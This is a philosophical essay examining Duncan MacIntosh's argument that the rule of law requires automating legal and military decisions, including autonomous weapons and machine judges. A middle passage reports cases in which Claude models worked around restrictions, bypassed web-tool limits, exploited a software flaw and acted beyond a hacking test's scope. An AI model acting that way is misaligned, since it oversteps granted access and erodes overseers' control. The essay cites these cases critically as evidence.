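# Duncan MacIntosh's argument that the rule of law requires automating the law

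## What the article argues and where it came from

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), Duncan MacIntosh argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to make, administer and enforce law as far as possible. He applies this to the law of war too, and so to weapons that kill without waiting for a human order.

MacIntosh is a professor of philosophy at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. His university profile, *Duncan MacIntosh*, lists decision theory, metaethics and the philosophy of law and of war among his subjects. Much of his earlier writing concerns rational choice, the study of what it makes sense for a person to do given what she wants and expects. A 1989 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, discusses David Gauthier's claim that a person can rationally co-operate in a prisoner's dilemma if she has adopted a disposition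 to hold back from maximising her own gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both co-operate. An interest in binding oneself beforehand carries over naturally to weapons, since a person who launches a weapon that nobody can recall has bound herself in much the same way.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter here. Distinction (MacIntosh writes "distinctness") requires fighters to spare civilians, necessity allows force only for important military aims, and proportionality requires fighters to keep the harm in proportion to the aim. A commander who wants to bomb a railway bridge must therefore aim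 at the bridge and not at the village beside it, must need the bridge destroyed for an important military aim, and must not expect to do the villagers more harm than destroying the bridge would justify.

The rule of law is the ideal that people are governed by public, general rules, applied impartially, and not by the will of particular persons. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) uses a fuller account from the legal scholar Paul Gowder, which has three requirements. Regularity means that officials use force only under honest and reasonable readings of rules that already exist and are reasonably specific. Publicity means that the state makes its rules known, explains how they apply to a given person, and lets that person argue back. Generality means that neither the rules nor the officials' readings of them draw distinctions between people that public reasons cannot justify. MacIntosh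 uses a thinner account, in which the point of the rule of law is that people should live by principles impartially and to everyone's benefit.

### From conference paper to article

MacIntosh wrote the first version for a conference on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law hosted in November 2014. Dalhousie University (2015) described the center as a think tank that brings academics together with military personnel, defence executives, lawyers, spies and whistleblowers. Most of the draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (2014), lists situations in which MacIntosh thinks an autonomous weapon would be the right thing to use, with replies to objections. The argument about law takes up a few pages near the beginning and returns in a set of "second thoughts" towards the end.

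In October 2015 Temple University's law school held a one-day workshop co-sponsored by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The host explained in *Autonomous Legal Reasoning*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that experts tended to discuss cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons separately, and that the workshop was meant to bring those discussions together. The host also announced that the Temple International and Comparative Law Journal would publish a series of short pieces from the day. MacIntosh's article appeared there in spring 2016. By then he had separated the material on law from the catalogue of weapons cases, much of which became the chapter *Fire and Forget* (2021).

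The versions differ over how much of the law machines should take over. In the first sentence of the 2014 draft, MacIntosh defends automating the formulation, administration and enforcement of law. But a few lines later, when he states what his argument requires, he names only administration and enforcement. In the 2016 article, he includes formulation in the requirement. When he summarizes that article's argument in 2021, he again names only administration and enforcement.

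This may just be loose wording. But the difference is real, because an official's bias is a reason to take the application of a rule out of her hands, whereas someone who makes a rule has to decide what it is for. In stating the article's main conclusion, MacIntosh calls the machines "perfect administrators and enforcers of law" and does not mention legislating. He argues separately for automating law-making, on the grounds that law already contains rules for making rules, such as those in a constitution, and that a programmer could write these into a machine too.

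### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rule of law aims at having people live by impartial principles that benefit all.
2. Human officials fall short of this aim. They are partial, biased and weak-willed, they tire, and they cannot work out everything that follows from the principles they apply.
3. People could build machines that lack these failings.
4. Law consists largely of rules, and rules can serve as a machine's program.
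5. Law divides its labour. Legislators decide what the law is, judges decide guilt and penalty, police decide whom to arrest, and no single machine would have to do all of this.
6. Each agent need only be competent in its own role, and even there people put up with some mistakes.
7. Those in the lower ranks already carry out the decisions of those above them almost automatically.
8. So the values of the rule of law require people to automate it as far as possible.

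MacIntosh wants to automate the law because of his complaint about human officials, and he uses his account of rules, roles and ranks to argue that it can be done. He goes further than those who hold that a programmer could build the three rules of the law of war into a robot. On his view, machines would take the rule of law to its logical extreme: "For robots are algorithm-driven; and so, in its fullest fruition, is law." He adds that the loftier parts of the job are easier to automate. Checking a tax return is simple once someone has entered the figures, whereas recognising the signature on a cheque was very hard at the time he wrote.

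His point about roles uses a variation on the Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge converses in writing with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the people. A machine would pass a moral version if nobody could tell its conduct from that of a good agent. MacIntosh observes that nobody has to pass what he calls a "God level" moral Turing test, which would mean acting as an all-knowing and faultless agent would in any circumstance. At most, the whole system has to pass. An investigator expert at gathering evidence need not know how to pick a jury, and neither would a machine that gathered evidence. In the 2014 draft, the standard was a paradigmatically wise human being. Raising it to omniscience makes it easier to concede that no individual has to pass, since no human official would pass that test either.

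From this, MacIntosh concludes that machines must do the jobs of the agents they replace at least as well as fallible people do, and that the system the machines form must meet a similar standard. He cites Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's version of the idea for war, which allows an army to deploy a robot once someone can demonstrate that it respects the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances.

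MacIntosh bases the whole argument on impartiality and does not appeal to predictability, which defenders of the rule of law often praise because people who know in advance what officials will do can plan their lives around it. Sparks and Jayaram do count predictability among the gains from automation, so long as the system is transparent enough for people to anticipate its results.

### Whether the steps hold

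The complaint about officials' prejudices is in tension with the claim that officials already work almost automatically. Police and judges who carry out higher decisions much as a machine would have little room to act on their prejudices, so replacing them gains little. If their prejudices do serious damage, they must have a good deal of latitude, and a machine could not easily take over work that involves more than plain rule-following. As an example of such latitude, Sparks and Jayaram cite the "reasonable suspicion" standard for police searches, which is so vague that authorities often defer to the police in applying it.

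MacIntosh's argument for automation is strongest where the rules are exact but people enforce them selectively. A traffic officer might tear up a friend's ticket, for example, while a camera would record the violation whoever was driving. How much of the law is like that depends on what law is, and MacIntosh himself goes on to contrast law as the literal application of rules with law as argument about them.

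MacIntosh admits that the machines' human designers have biases, but replies that they work under better conditions than an official dealing with a case. They can program at leisure, away from the urgency of real situations, while colleagues, citizens, legislators and judges check the work, overseers examine it for bias and interest groups give their views. This is a good answer to worries about haste, exhaustion and temper. It does much less about a prejudice that designers and reviewers share, since none of them is likely to notice it, and a designer who wants a slanted result also has time to produce one. Legislatures already draft at leisure, with committees and consultation, and still pass unfair statutes. MacIntosh has just called the machines perfect, but he claims only a "hope" here, which is modest support for that description.

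Sparks and Jayaram respond to a sharper form of the same worry, that an automated system is merely a tool by which its makers impose their will. They reply in part that even such a tool applies a general decision its makers made beforehand, so a person no longer depends on what an official decides in her particular case. They do not think this is enough, because a bank's loan program that encodes the bankers' interests is still the bankers' tool. They hold that a system escapes the objection only if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. MacIntosh mentions citizens and interest groups among his reviewers, but he does not make the machine's authority depend on them, and his argument seems to need some such condition.

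MacIntosh argues that people keep a justice system that sometimes convicts the wrong person, so they should not demand perfection of machines. But a program repeats its mistake whenever the same facts recur, while human mistakes are scattered. Suppose a fine stands only if two officials approve it, and each wrongly approves one in twenty bad fines. If their mistakes are independent, one bad fine in 400 gets through. If copies of a program that wrongly approves only one in fifty replace both officials, they make the same mistakes, so the second check catches nothing. One bad fine in fifty then gets through, eight times as many as before, even though the program wrongly approves fewer than either official did.

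MacIntosh's condition covers this, since he asks that the whole system reach the human standard as well as each machine in it. The example shows why the requirement on the whole system is important. Machines that are each competent in their own role don't make a competent system if they all share the same flaw. The flaw may also fall repeatedly on one kind of person, which would breach generality even if no one intended it. However, a repeated error leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and one correction fixes every copy of the machine, whereas the scattered errors of a thousand tired magistrates are harder to find and correct. Whether repeated errors are worse than scattered ones therefore depends a good deal on who is checking, and on whether the second check is a copy of the first.

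The argument also assumes that machines follow the rules people give them. The programs MacIntosh mentions, such as the tax calculator, do follow their explicit instructions. Language models acquire their behaviour largely through training, a route he also allows for when he suggests that a robot might learn morality by copying human reflexes, and they have followed rules less consistently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's model, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude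 AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it had seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

A more serious episode occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The conditions were unusual in that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the task was itself a hacking exercise. In a September 2026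 assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that its models had always kept trying to solve the exercise they were given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task.

The models pursued an assigned goal past the limits on how they might pursue it, which is unlike the failings on MacIntosh's list, such as partiality, fatigue and weakness of will. In an official that is a grave fault, because the rule of law exists in large part to restrain officials. A machine that caught every burglar by ignoring the rules on warrants would be impartial but lawless. The figure of nine in 43 is also evidence against the idea that a machine will at least treat like cases alike. MacIntosh could fairly answer that he wrote about what people could build, and he does make an exception for the limits of technology at a given time. But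 he needs one machine that is as exact as the tax calculator and as wide-ranging as a language model, and the step from rules to programs does not produce one.

Sparks and Jayaram, who do not discuss MacIntosh, reach a similar conclusion, but their argument depends less on how bad officials are. They start from the neo-republican view of freedom, which they take chiefly from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Laws reduce this kind of domination, but somebody has to apply them, and wherever an official has discretion, the citizen again depends on that official's will. An automated system has no will, so replacing the official with one removes the dependence.

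If training and supervision could make judges perfectly fair, MacIntosh would lose most of his motive for replacing them. Sparks and Jayaram would still have theirs, since a fair judge with discretion still holds power over the defendant. Their argument covers only administration, enforcement and adjudication. It leaves law-making to elected representatives, so it doesn't support the most ambitious part of MacIntosh's thesis. They are also uneasy about their own position, because a citizen can criticise a machine's decision but cannot sensibly blame or resent the machine, and they suspect that officials' exposure to blame is part of what makes rulers and ruled members of one democratic community.

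That suspicion bears on the word "require" in MacIntosh's conclusion. If machines would serve impartiality better, that is a reason to use them, but other reasons can outweigh it, including some that come from the rule of law itself. On Gowder's account, the rule of law also demands that the state explain its decisions and hear the person's reply, so a more impartial tribunal that could do neither might satisfy it less well. MacIntosh's claim would be safer if it said only that people have reason to prefer machines to the extent that they value impartial application of the law and machines really provide it. He seems at times to accept this reading. Late in the article, he grants that the cost of making machines that can feel might remove the original motive for automating the law. In his main example, an autonomous weapon sent into a civil war, he writes only that a commitment to the rule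 of law "may" require using the weapon.

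## An autonomous weapon in a civil war and a machine general

MacIntosh's main military example is an outside state tempted to arm one side in a civil war. Because of past religious conflicts, the state fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge and oppression as well as for victory. MacIntosh suggests that the state might do better to send autonomous weapons it has programmed itself. He thinks these would be more "legally just and temperate", would spare more lives, and would make a lasting peace more likely by interrupting the cycle of revenge.

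MacIntosh regards this as closer to the rule of law because it changes who decides to kill. If the state hands over ordinary artillery, a local commander decides whether to shell the village across the river, and he may have lost a brother to people from that village. The autonomous weapon would apply a rule that its programmers wrote far from the fighting. The rule would be the same for villages of either faith, and the commander could not make exceptions to it.

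However, the example replaces both local fighters with outsiders and people with machines. Soldiers from the outside state would have no part in the religious feud either, so much of the gain in impartiality would come from sending outsiders of any kind. Machines would add some impartiality, since foreign soldiers also grow angry when their friends die. But a large part of their appeal is that they are cheap and that nobody mourns them. MacIntosh makes this point separately in the 2014 draft, arguing that autonomous weapons would let rich countries intervene where they have a duty to help but little national interest, such as in Africa rather than the oil-rich Middle East. That may be a good reason to send machines, but it has little to do with the rule of law.

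### Whose law, and who binds the state

The law of war binds both sides in a civil war, so a weapon that obeyed it would apply rules that the outside state did not invent. But those rules govern only how people fight, and the outside state chooses which side should win. It also decides what the law of war leaves vague, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. It would probably keep the program secret, because an enemy who knew the targeting rules could evade them. A villager on the losing side would live under rules that a foreign government chose and that she could not read, which falls well short of Gowder's requirement of publicity.

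MacIntosh considers a related objection, that a machine built from existing laws would carry out only a local conception of morality, such as that of the United States rather than Iraq. He replies that a programmer could include rules for finding the right moral rules, just as they could include rules for making law. He says that only a few moral principles are serious candidates, such as respecting natural rights, maximising happiness or fulfilling mutually advantageous contracts, and that they mostly lead to the same actions. He hopes a "Theory of Moral Everything" will unite them. His evidence of convergence is the growing balance between free markets and welfare provision in modern states. But agreement about markets and welfare is little help in a religious war, where the two sides may not even accept the same procedure for settling what the law is.

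MacIntosh comes close to conceding the difficulty in the epilogue to the 2014 draft, where he imagines a machine that would kill only those unjust aggressors whom nothing else could stop, and would imprison others only where gentler remedies failed. It would offer everyone else with a grievance work, apologies, redress, education and therapy, funded by taxing the unjustly wealthy. No such machine exists, so people have to do its work, but "each polity is partial to its own people". He adds that he would "take it all back" if he did not think that the people deploying autonomous weapons would mostly belong to a system resembling the rest of this ideal machine. Neither the 2016 article nor the 2021 chapter repeats this condition, although the chapter assumes that whoever launches the weapon has morally approvable goals.

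Given this condition, someone who doubts that powerful states intervene in civil wars out of impartial justice has a reason, on MacIntosh's own terms, to reject the weapons. In the draft he argued that only a massive industrial society could build the larger weapons and only a roughly just society could become so large, so the societies able to use them would tend to have the right to. That argument was weak in 2014 and looks weaker now that Russia has used Lancet drones in Ukraine, as Kevin Jon Heller reports in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). These drones can circle an area and strike without further human intervention, though Heller notes that it is unclear whether their crews have used them in that way.

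MacIntosh also hopes that automation will cure partiality, because people can arrange beforehand for a machine to do the impartial thing that they would later be tempted to avoid. This works only if the state cannot later override the machine, which is a problem in a civil war. If the state can recall or reprogram its weapons, it can adapt them to its own interests as the war changes. If it can't, they may keep fighting after a truce. MacIntosh says that armies are wrong to lay landmines without a plan for deactivating them, and he notes that a radio link for recalling a weapon also gives the enemy a way to hack it. He would accept mines that decay into something harmless, and an expiry date might work for other weapons. Letting a neutral body control a stop signal would constrain the state more, but the state's compliance with the law would then depend on that body and not just on the program.

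Donovan Phillips responds to MacIntosh by name in *The Automation of Authority* (2021), which appeared in a book that MacIntosh co-edited. Phillips considers the decision to begin hostilities, which just war theory reserves for a legitimate authority, usually a state that represents its citizens. He imagines a system that watches armed groups abroad, detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot remove, and strikes with as little bloodshed as possible. Even in this ideal case, he asks who went to war, since the government may learn of the attack only once it is under way. One reply is that the state authorised the system in advance. Phillips thinks MacIntosh cannot give this reply, because MacIntosh's machines would fight in the name of justice and not to carry out a nation's political will.

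That seems too quick, since a legislature can authorise a court to do justice without dictating its verdicts. Phillips's argument about vetoes is stronger. Drawing on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, he holds that the people in whose name a state fights should be able to stop the war, and so should the people it is supposed to benefit, as Kuwaitis were in the Gulf War. A standing authorisation gives neither group that chance. In MacIntosh's example the outside government does decide to intervene, so its own citizens could still object. The local allies are worse off, because fighters can put down their rifles when they have had enough but could not call off weapons that run on a foreign program. Phillips does not treat the problem as decisive, and leaves open whether theorists should revise the requirement of authority instead. He also finds it hard to imagine a competent autonomous system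 starting the Iraq War.

### WebGeneral

The weapon in the civil war has to find its own targets, but MacIntosh also describes a machine, "WebGeneral", that would have no direct view of the battlefield. Modelled on the medical website WebMD, it would ask a platoon leader about a proposed mission's risks to soldiers and civilians and the importance of its target. It would then authorise or refuse the mission according to the principles of distinction, necessity and proportionality. MacIntosh compares it to the checklists that officials use to decide whether to admit refugees. Those officials, he says, already work as very slow cogs in a machine that policy makers designed.

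MacIntosh thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier because perception is harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and it also underlies his contrast between tax returns and signatures. A soldier has to pick out a rifle in a dark doorway, whereas a general can work from someone else's description.

But that description comes from a person in the middle of a war. Suppose WebGeneral permits up to two expected civilian deaths for a target of a certain importance. A platoon leader who has just lost men to a machine gun in a farmhouse thinks an attack would kill four civilians, but types "two". The program applies its rule correctly and authorises the attack. MacIntosh wanted to remove anger and partiality from the decision, but here they still affect it through the figures the platoon leader enters. To check those figures,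 the machine general would need access to the machine soldier's sensors.

Machine perception has improved greatly since 2016. Kevin Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, lists image recognition among the once prohibitively difficult-seeming problems on which researchers have made breakthroughs. Heller cites one system that recognises objects with about 95 per cent accuracy and another that detects weapons about as well. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that both figures come from the companies' own material, and that the weapons detector is for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

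Even a correct accuracy figure of 95 per cent can mislead. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time, with armed and unarmed people alike, and scans a crowd of 1,000 in which ten people are armed. It would flag nine or ten of the armed people and about fifty of the unarmed, so most of the people it flagged would be unarmed. Schwarz and Renic add that software has particular trouble recognising what people are doing, especially from varying angles or in bad weather. Their technical evidence dates from 2020 to 2024, and some of those limits will have changed. But progress has probably helped most with recognising objects that have a fixed shape, such as tanks and aircraft, and less with telling whether a man with a rifle is attacking or surrendering.

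The technology for a machine general has also advanced. A language model can read a mission plan in ordinary prose, so WebGeneral would no longer need a fixed questionnaire. But armies have automated other jobs first. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites a newspaper report of a Ukrainian quadcopter that locked on to a man and then flew itself, tracking him by camera. In the American targeting program Project Maven, according to Schwarz and Renic, software nominates targets and a person approves as many as 80 an hour. WebGeneral would reverse those roles, with people proposing attacks and a machine approving them. Maven's designers left approval to a person, although MacIntosh thought that job the easiest to automate, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the main obstacle.

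### Human control and moral control

Many critics want a person in that job on principle. They call for meaningful human control, which means that a human, not a machine, decides on each use of lethal force. Peter Asaro, in a 2016 chapter that MacIntosh cites, argues that public morality and human dignity require this and that states should write it into law. He appeals to the Martens Clause, a passage in the treaties on the law of war that keeps people under the protection of humane principles and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Heller sets out three conditions for such control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The person in control must know the target area well enough to react to surprises, have time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort the attack quickly.

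In note 43 of the article, MacIntosh discusses a puzzle from the political scientist Michael Horowitz: whether there is enough human control when a machine general orders a killing and a human soldier carries it out almost robotically, as he was trained to. MacIntosh answers that this matters less than whether there is enough "control by morality", and that a machine general might provide more of it than a human one. In the 2021 chapter he calls this "meaningful moral control" and defends it by arguing that we would choose a good robot who would kill only someone deserving of death over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving of it.

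No doubt we would, but MacIntosh tells us beforehand which one is good. In a real war, somebody has to find out by testing the weapon before it is used, watching it in use or investigating what it did. If people do this, they are still exercising control, but at another stage. If a second machine does it, somebody has to check that machine. "Control by morality" describes the purpose of control well, but it doesn't specify who exercises it.

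MacIntosh can accept this and still resist Asaro, because checking a weapon before launch is different from approving each shot. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a lawyer, wants human judgment at the last moment before a weapon kills, when someone could still call it off. MacIntosh replies that a person's judgment may be clearest at launch, and that second thoughts may come from confusion or squeamishness. The dispute then narrows to when people should exercise control, and which people should do so. In the civil war, those who checked the weapons would presumably work for the state that sent them, so the worry in the epilogue about partial polities applies to them too.

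### Whether machines can follow the law of war

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who chaired a committee opposed to robot weapons, debated MacIntosh in Halifax in March 2018. According to the University of King's College's *Noel Sharkey & Duncan MacIntosh square off over a future with robot weapons* (2018), Sharkey argued that the law requires soldiers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and that an algorithm cannot do this because it cannot exercise judgement in unexpected battlefield situations. He added that robots, unlike humans, can't answer for their actions. He also feared that robots would speed up war without replacing human fighting, because people would fight on after their robots had lost.

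The rule about doubt is easier to program than Sharkey allowed, because a weapon can hold its fire whenever the estimated probability that someone is a combatant falls below a threshold. The difficulty is making that estimate accurate, since the rule doesn't protect a civilian whom the machine wrongly rates as very likely to be a combatant. The people who send a robot can still be held accountable for it, whether or not the robot itself can be. MacIntosh holds in the 2021 chapter that a commander may be to blame for delegating to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable, though he would permit the risk if disaster were very unlikely and the moral gain large enough.

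His main reply to Sharkey was that armies should learn what a weapon is designed to do and use it only on suitable missions, such as aerial combat or patrolling a demilitarised zone. He said an army needs "a vastly more intelligent machine" where combatants may be surrendering, or where there are child soldiers or civilians. This is sensible, but it counts against his own example. Civil wars are full of such people, so a weapon designed for aerial combat would not suit the war in which he wanted to show its value.

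Schieman, who teaches at West Point, asks what obeying the law of war would involve. He is answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that armed robots need only do better than human soldiers. He does not mention MacIntosh, but his argument bears directly on the claim that rules can serve as a machine's program. He observes that some laws are almost as exact as a line of code while others are very abstract, and that anyone who follows the law has to handle both. The key words are also vague. A duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians can demand a lot or very little, depending on what counts as reasonable. And a rule usually doesn't apply alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, and nobody could work that out from the sentence alone.

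One answer is that an army needs only a machine whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not it follows any rule. Schieman has some sympathy with this, but he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn only an approximation of the ban on targeting civilians, with exceptions nobody intended and nobody can find by inspecting the machine. He also thought that trained systems coped badly with cases unlike their training data. Language models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, and a programmer can give them the text of the Geneva Conventions. But his first worry still applies, since Anthropic's models overstepped limits even when the task's scope was stated.

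Heller first argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machines with an ideal human who sees accurately and keeps calm, though no real soldier is like that. He describes an experiment in which naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. The officers neglected how common real threats were and favoured evidence for conclusions they had already reached, and experienced officers did no better than trainees.

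Heller expects the same failings in anyone who supervises a weapon, along with some new ones. People trust automated systems too much, and neither expertise nor warnings prevent this. Warnings can also make people trust the systems too little. The crew of the USS Vincennes ignored correct information from their own combat system that an aircraft was climbing, and shot down an Iranian airliner. Heller would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", because people who program and activate a weapon decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins". MacIntosh had made much the same case for programming at leisure.

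Schwarz and Renic, who do not discuss MacIntosh, argue that Heller compares humans as they are with machines as they might one day be, and so makes the mistake he finds in others. Marta Bo, another respondent whom Heller quotes, doubts that anyone can compare the two without statistics on how often soldiers make targeting errors. She adds that most armies combine people and machines, so it is more useful to ask how well they work together.

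In his 2025 reply, Heller grants that nobody knows how good the weapons will become, and says that a state that wants to use one must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that situation. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He also contends that the law of war already has a "machine logic", since it depends mostly on visible signs such as a uniform or raised hands. This point is strong for conventional armies but much weaker in civil wars because, as Phillips notes, fighters outside state armies often wear no uniform and rely on being hard to identify.

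Heller's burden of proof improves on a bare appeal to moral control because it establishes who must produce the evidence, but the question of who would judge it remains open. He insists that states must not leave the legal review of new weapons to the companies that sell them, though a state reviewing its own weapon is not disinterested either.

International rules could provide an outside check, but governments have only begun to write them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement,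 and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, the checks on a state that sent its own autonomous weapons into another country's civil war would be the existing law of war and any review by its own lawyers.

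## A machine judge and the question of what law is

After giving the civil war example, MacIntosh acknowledges that his view "may presuppose a false conception of what law is." A machine that follows rules can take over the law only to the extent that law consists of following rules, and many lawyers would deny that it does.

MacIntosh distinguishes two conceptions of law. On the rote conception, law is the literal, unbiased application of unambiguous rules. On the deliberation conception, law is argument about ambiguous rules, and people can always contest how a rule applies to a case. They debate what the rules should be, which narrower rules fit the spirit of the broader ones, and which verdict fits them all. On this view, people are mostly improvising, though the result may look like rule-following. MacIntosh even suggests that talk of laws would then be just a convenient way of speaking,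 since people could have asked instead what a virtuous person would do.

Law is easier to automate under the rote conception. But MacIntosh thinks machines could do some legal work even under the deliberation conception, because parts of the law leave almost nothing to argue about. His examples are parking enforcement and income tax, where a computer checks most people's returns against independent reports of their income and no human reviewer sees the returns.

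He also thinks that the rote conception demands more of a machine than it seems to. However clear a law is, people still have to decide whether to obey it, and "Knowing what law is means in part knowing that sometimes you should break it." Sometimes another law permits the breach, as when an ambulance driver may run a red light, but MacIntosh doubts that such permissions cover every case in which someone ought to break a law. Suppose a statute requires a town clerk to give the governor a list of residents' religions, and a militia leader has just become governor. The clerk should refuse, even if no law lets her. A machine that sent the list would, on MacIntosh's view, have failed to understand what law is. To refuse, it would need moral judgement as well as legal knowledge.

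MacIntosh is right about the clerk, but the point weakens his main argument. An official who may set a law aside when morality requires it, whether a person or a machine, has much of the discretion he wanted to remove. Competence in a single role is not enough either, since almost any role can produce a case in which someone should break the law. Machines could pass such cases to a person, but they would first have to recognise them, which takes some moral judgement.

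### Parking, tax and speed limits

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) also discusses parking and tax, and finds both less simple than MacIntosh does. He describes DoNotPay, an app that guides drivers through appeals against parking tickets. Its developer claims it won about 160,000 of 250,000 appeals. The figure suggests that parking law leaves a good deal to dispute, though it doesn't show that most tickets are wrong, since drivers who appeal probably have better grounds than drivers who pay. In New York, for instance, the app suggested that a medical emergency could excuse a driver, and somebody has to decide whether there was one. Pasquale expects that as such apps spread, more drivers will lie, and cities will watch the streets more closely to catch them.

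His point about tax is that automating a law can change it. He cites the tax scholar Lawrence Zelenak, who argues that Congress avoided imposing elaborate calculations on ordinary taxpayers when they filled in their returns on paper. Software removed that restraint, and the calculations grew until the tax became a "black box" to many of the people who pay it. A taxpayer who cannot work out what she owes lives under a less public law than before, even if a computer applies every provision by rote and without bias. MacIntosh could reply that Congress wrote the provisions and could simplify them. That is true, but a machine that can apply any rule, however complicated, removes one reason to keep rules simple.

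Speed limits ought to suit the rote conception even better, because a driver who exceeds the limit is liable whatever she intended. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented at a Stanford conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to the University of Oxford's *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and assigned 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the limits. The limit itself does not settle how to count offences, so the programmers had to choose. As the researchers explain in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), each could treat every reading above the limit as a separate offence, or an unbroken run of such readings as one.

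The choice greatly affects the number of tickets. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second, and the car spends a total of ten minutes above the limit, in four separate stretches. Applying the same limit to the same data, a program that counts readings issues 600 tickets, and a program that counts stretches issues four.

This supports the deliberation conception up to a point, since even a rule with a number in it needed interpreting. However, a legislature could settle the matter in one sentence, and the rote conception would then describe speeding law quite well. It is hard to know beforehand which questions the law leaves open. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading and stops the car, so he rarely has to decide how many offences a long drive contains. Automated enforcement raises that question, and a programmer will decide it if nobody else does.

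### Sentencing by remorse score

MacIntosh thinks people vastly overestimate how hard it would be to build a machine that could work within either conception. He imagines a machine that sentences offenders according to their remorse. A human interviews each offender and rates his remorse from one to ten. The machine then applies a fixed formula that gives lighter sentences for greater remorse.

MacIntosh expects the formula to strike people as crude at first. But law and morality leave wide latitude about the right sentence, so people might decide on reflection that they could live with it. They would then have learned from the machine how much detail their legal system really has. He compares this with trying to teach one's morality to people from another culture, which can make the teacher reconsider how much of it everybody needs to share.

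MacIntosh has a point about latitude in sentencing, since nobody can say why an offence deserves exactly 14 months and not 15. But a machine's ability to follow a standard is no evidence that the standard is good. For example, it would be even easier to build a machine that sentenced thieves by the weight of what they stole. It is also unclear whether people would be comfortable with a machine judge. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that the judge might make more errors.

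The interviewer is a bigger problem, because prejudice can enter through the score, just as the platoon leader's anger could enter through the figures given to WebGeneral. Suppose the formula starts at 24 months and subtracts two months for each point of remorse. One interviewer thinks a quiet, awkward man is cold and gives him a three, so he serves 18 months. Another interprets the same manner as shame and gives him a seven, so he serves ten. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills judges need to find facts, and that this is a difference in kind from human intelligence, not just in degree. Whether or not Paar is right, MacIntosh's design leaves the hardest part of the job to a person.

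### A judge that picks at random

MacIntosh's other machine judge deals with ambiguous rules. He models it on his picture of how human judges decide cases, which he formed partly by talking with a lawyer. In this picture, one reading of a case strikes the judge as right, and she then justifies it with legislation and earlier cases, although these would often have supported other readings too.

1. It takes the interpretations that the parties have put forward.
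2. It picks one at random.
3. It searches digitised case law for statements that entail the verdict to which that interpretation leads.
4. If it finds them, it presents them as the premises of an argument and issues the verdict as the conclusion.
5. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation.

In a footnote, MacIntosh adds that where the law is indeterminate, the machine could choose the verdict with the best social consequences, and if that still leaves a tie, it could choose at random. He thinks that people who did not know about the random choice might find the verdicts perfectly plausible, and the system liveable and just on its face. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because "good enough is all that law ever is." On his view, the law is too coarse to single out one right answer in such cases, so no one can ask more of a judge than a defensible answer.

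Suppose a city compensates shops that roadworks have "closed". The works block the front doors of two neighbouring bakeries for a month, and both bakers let a few customers in through the yard. On a strict reading, a shop is closed only if nobody can get in, so the city owes neither baker anything. On a generous reading, a shop is closed if it cannot trade in the usual way, so the city owes each of them £10,000. Earlier cases support both readings. On Monday the machine reasons validly from the generous reading and awards the first baker £10,000. On Tuesday it reasons just as validly from the strict reading and awards the second baker nothing.

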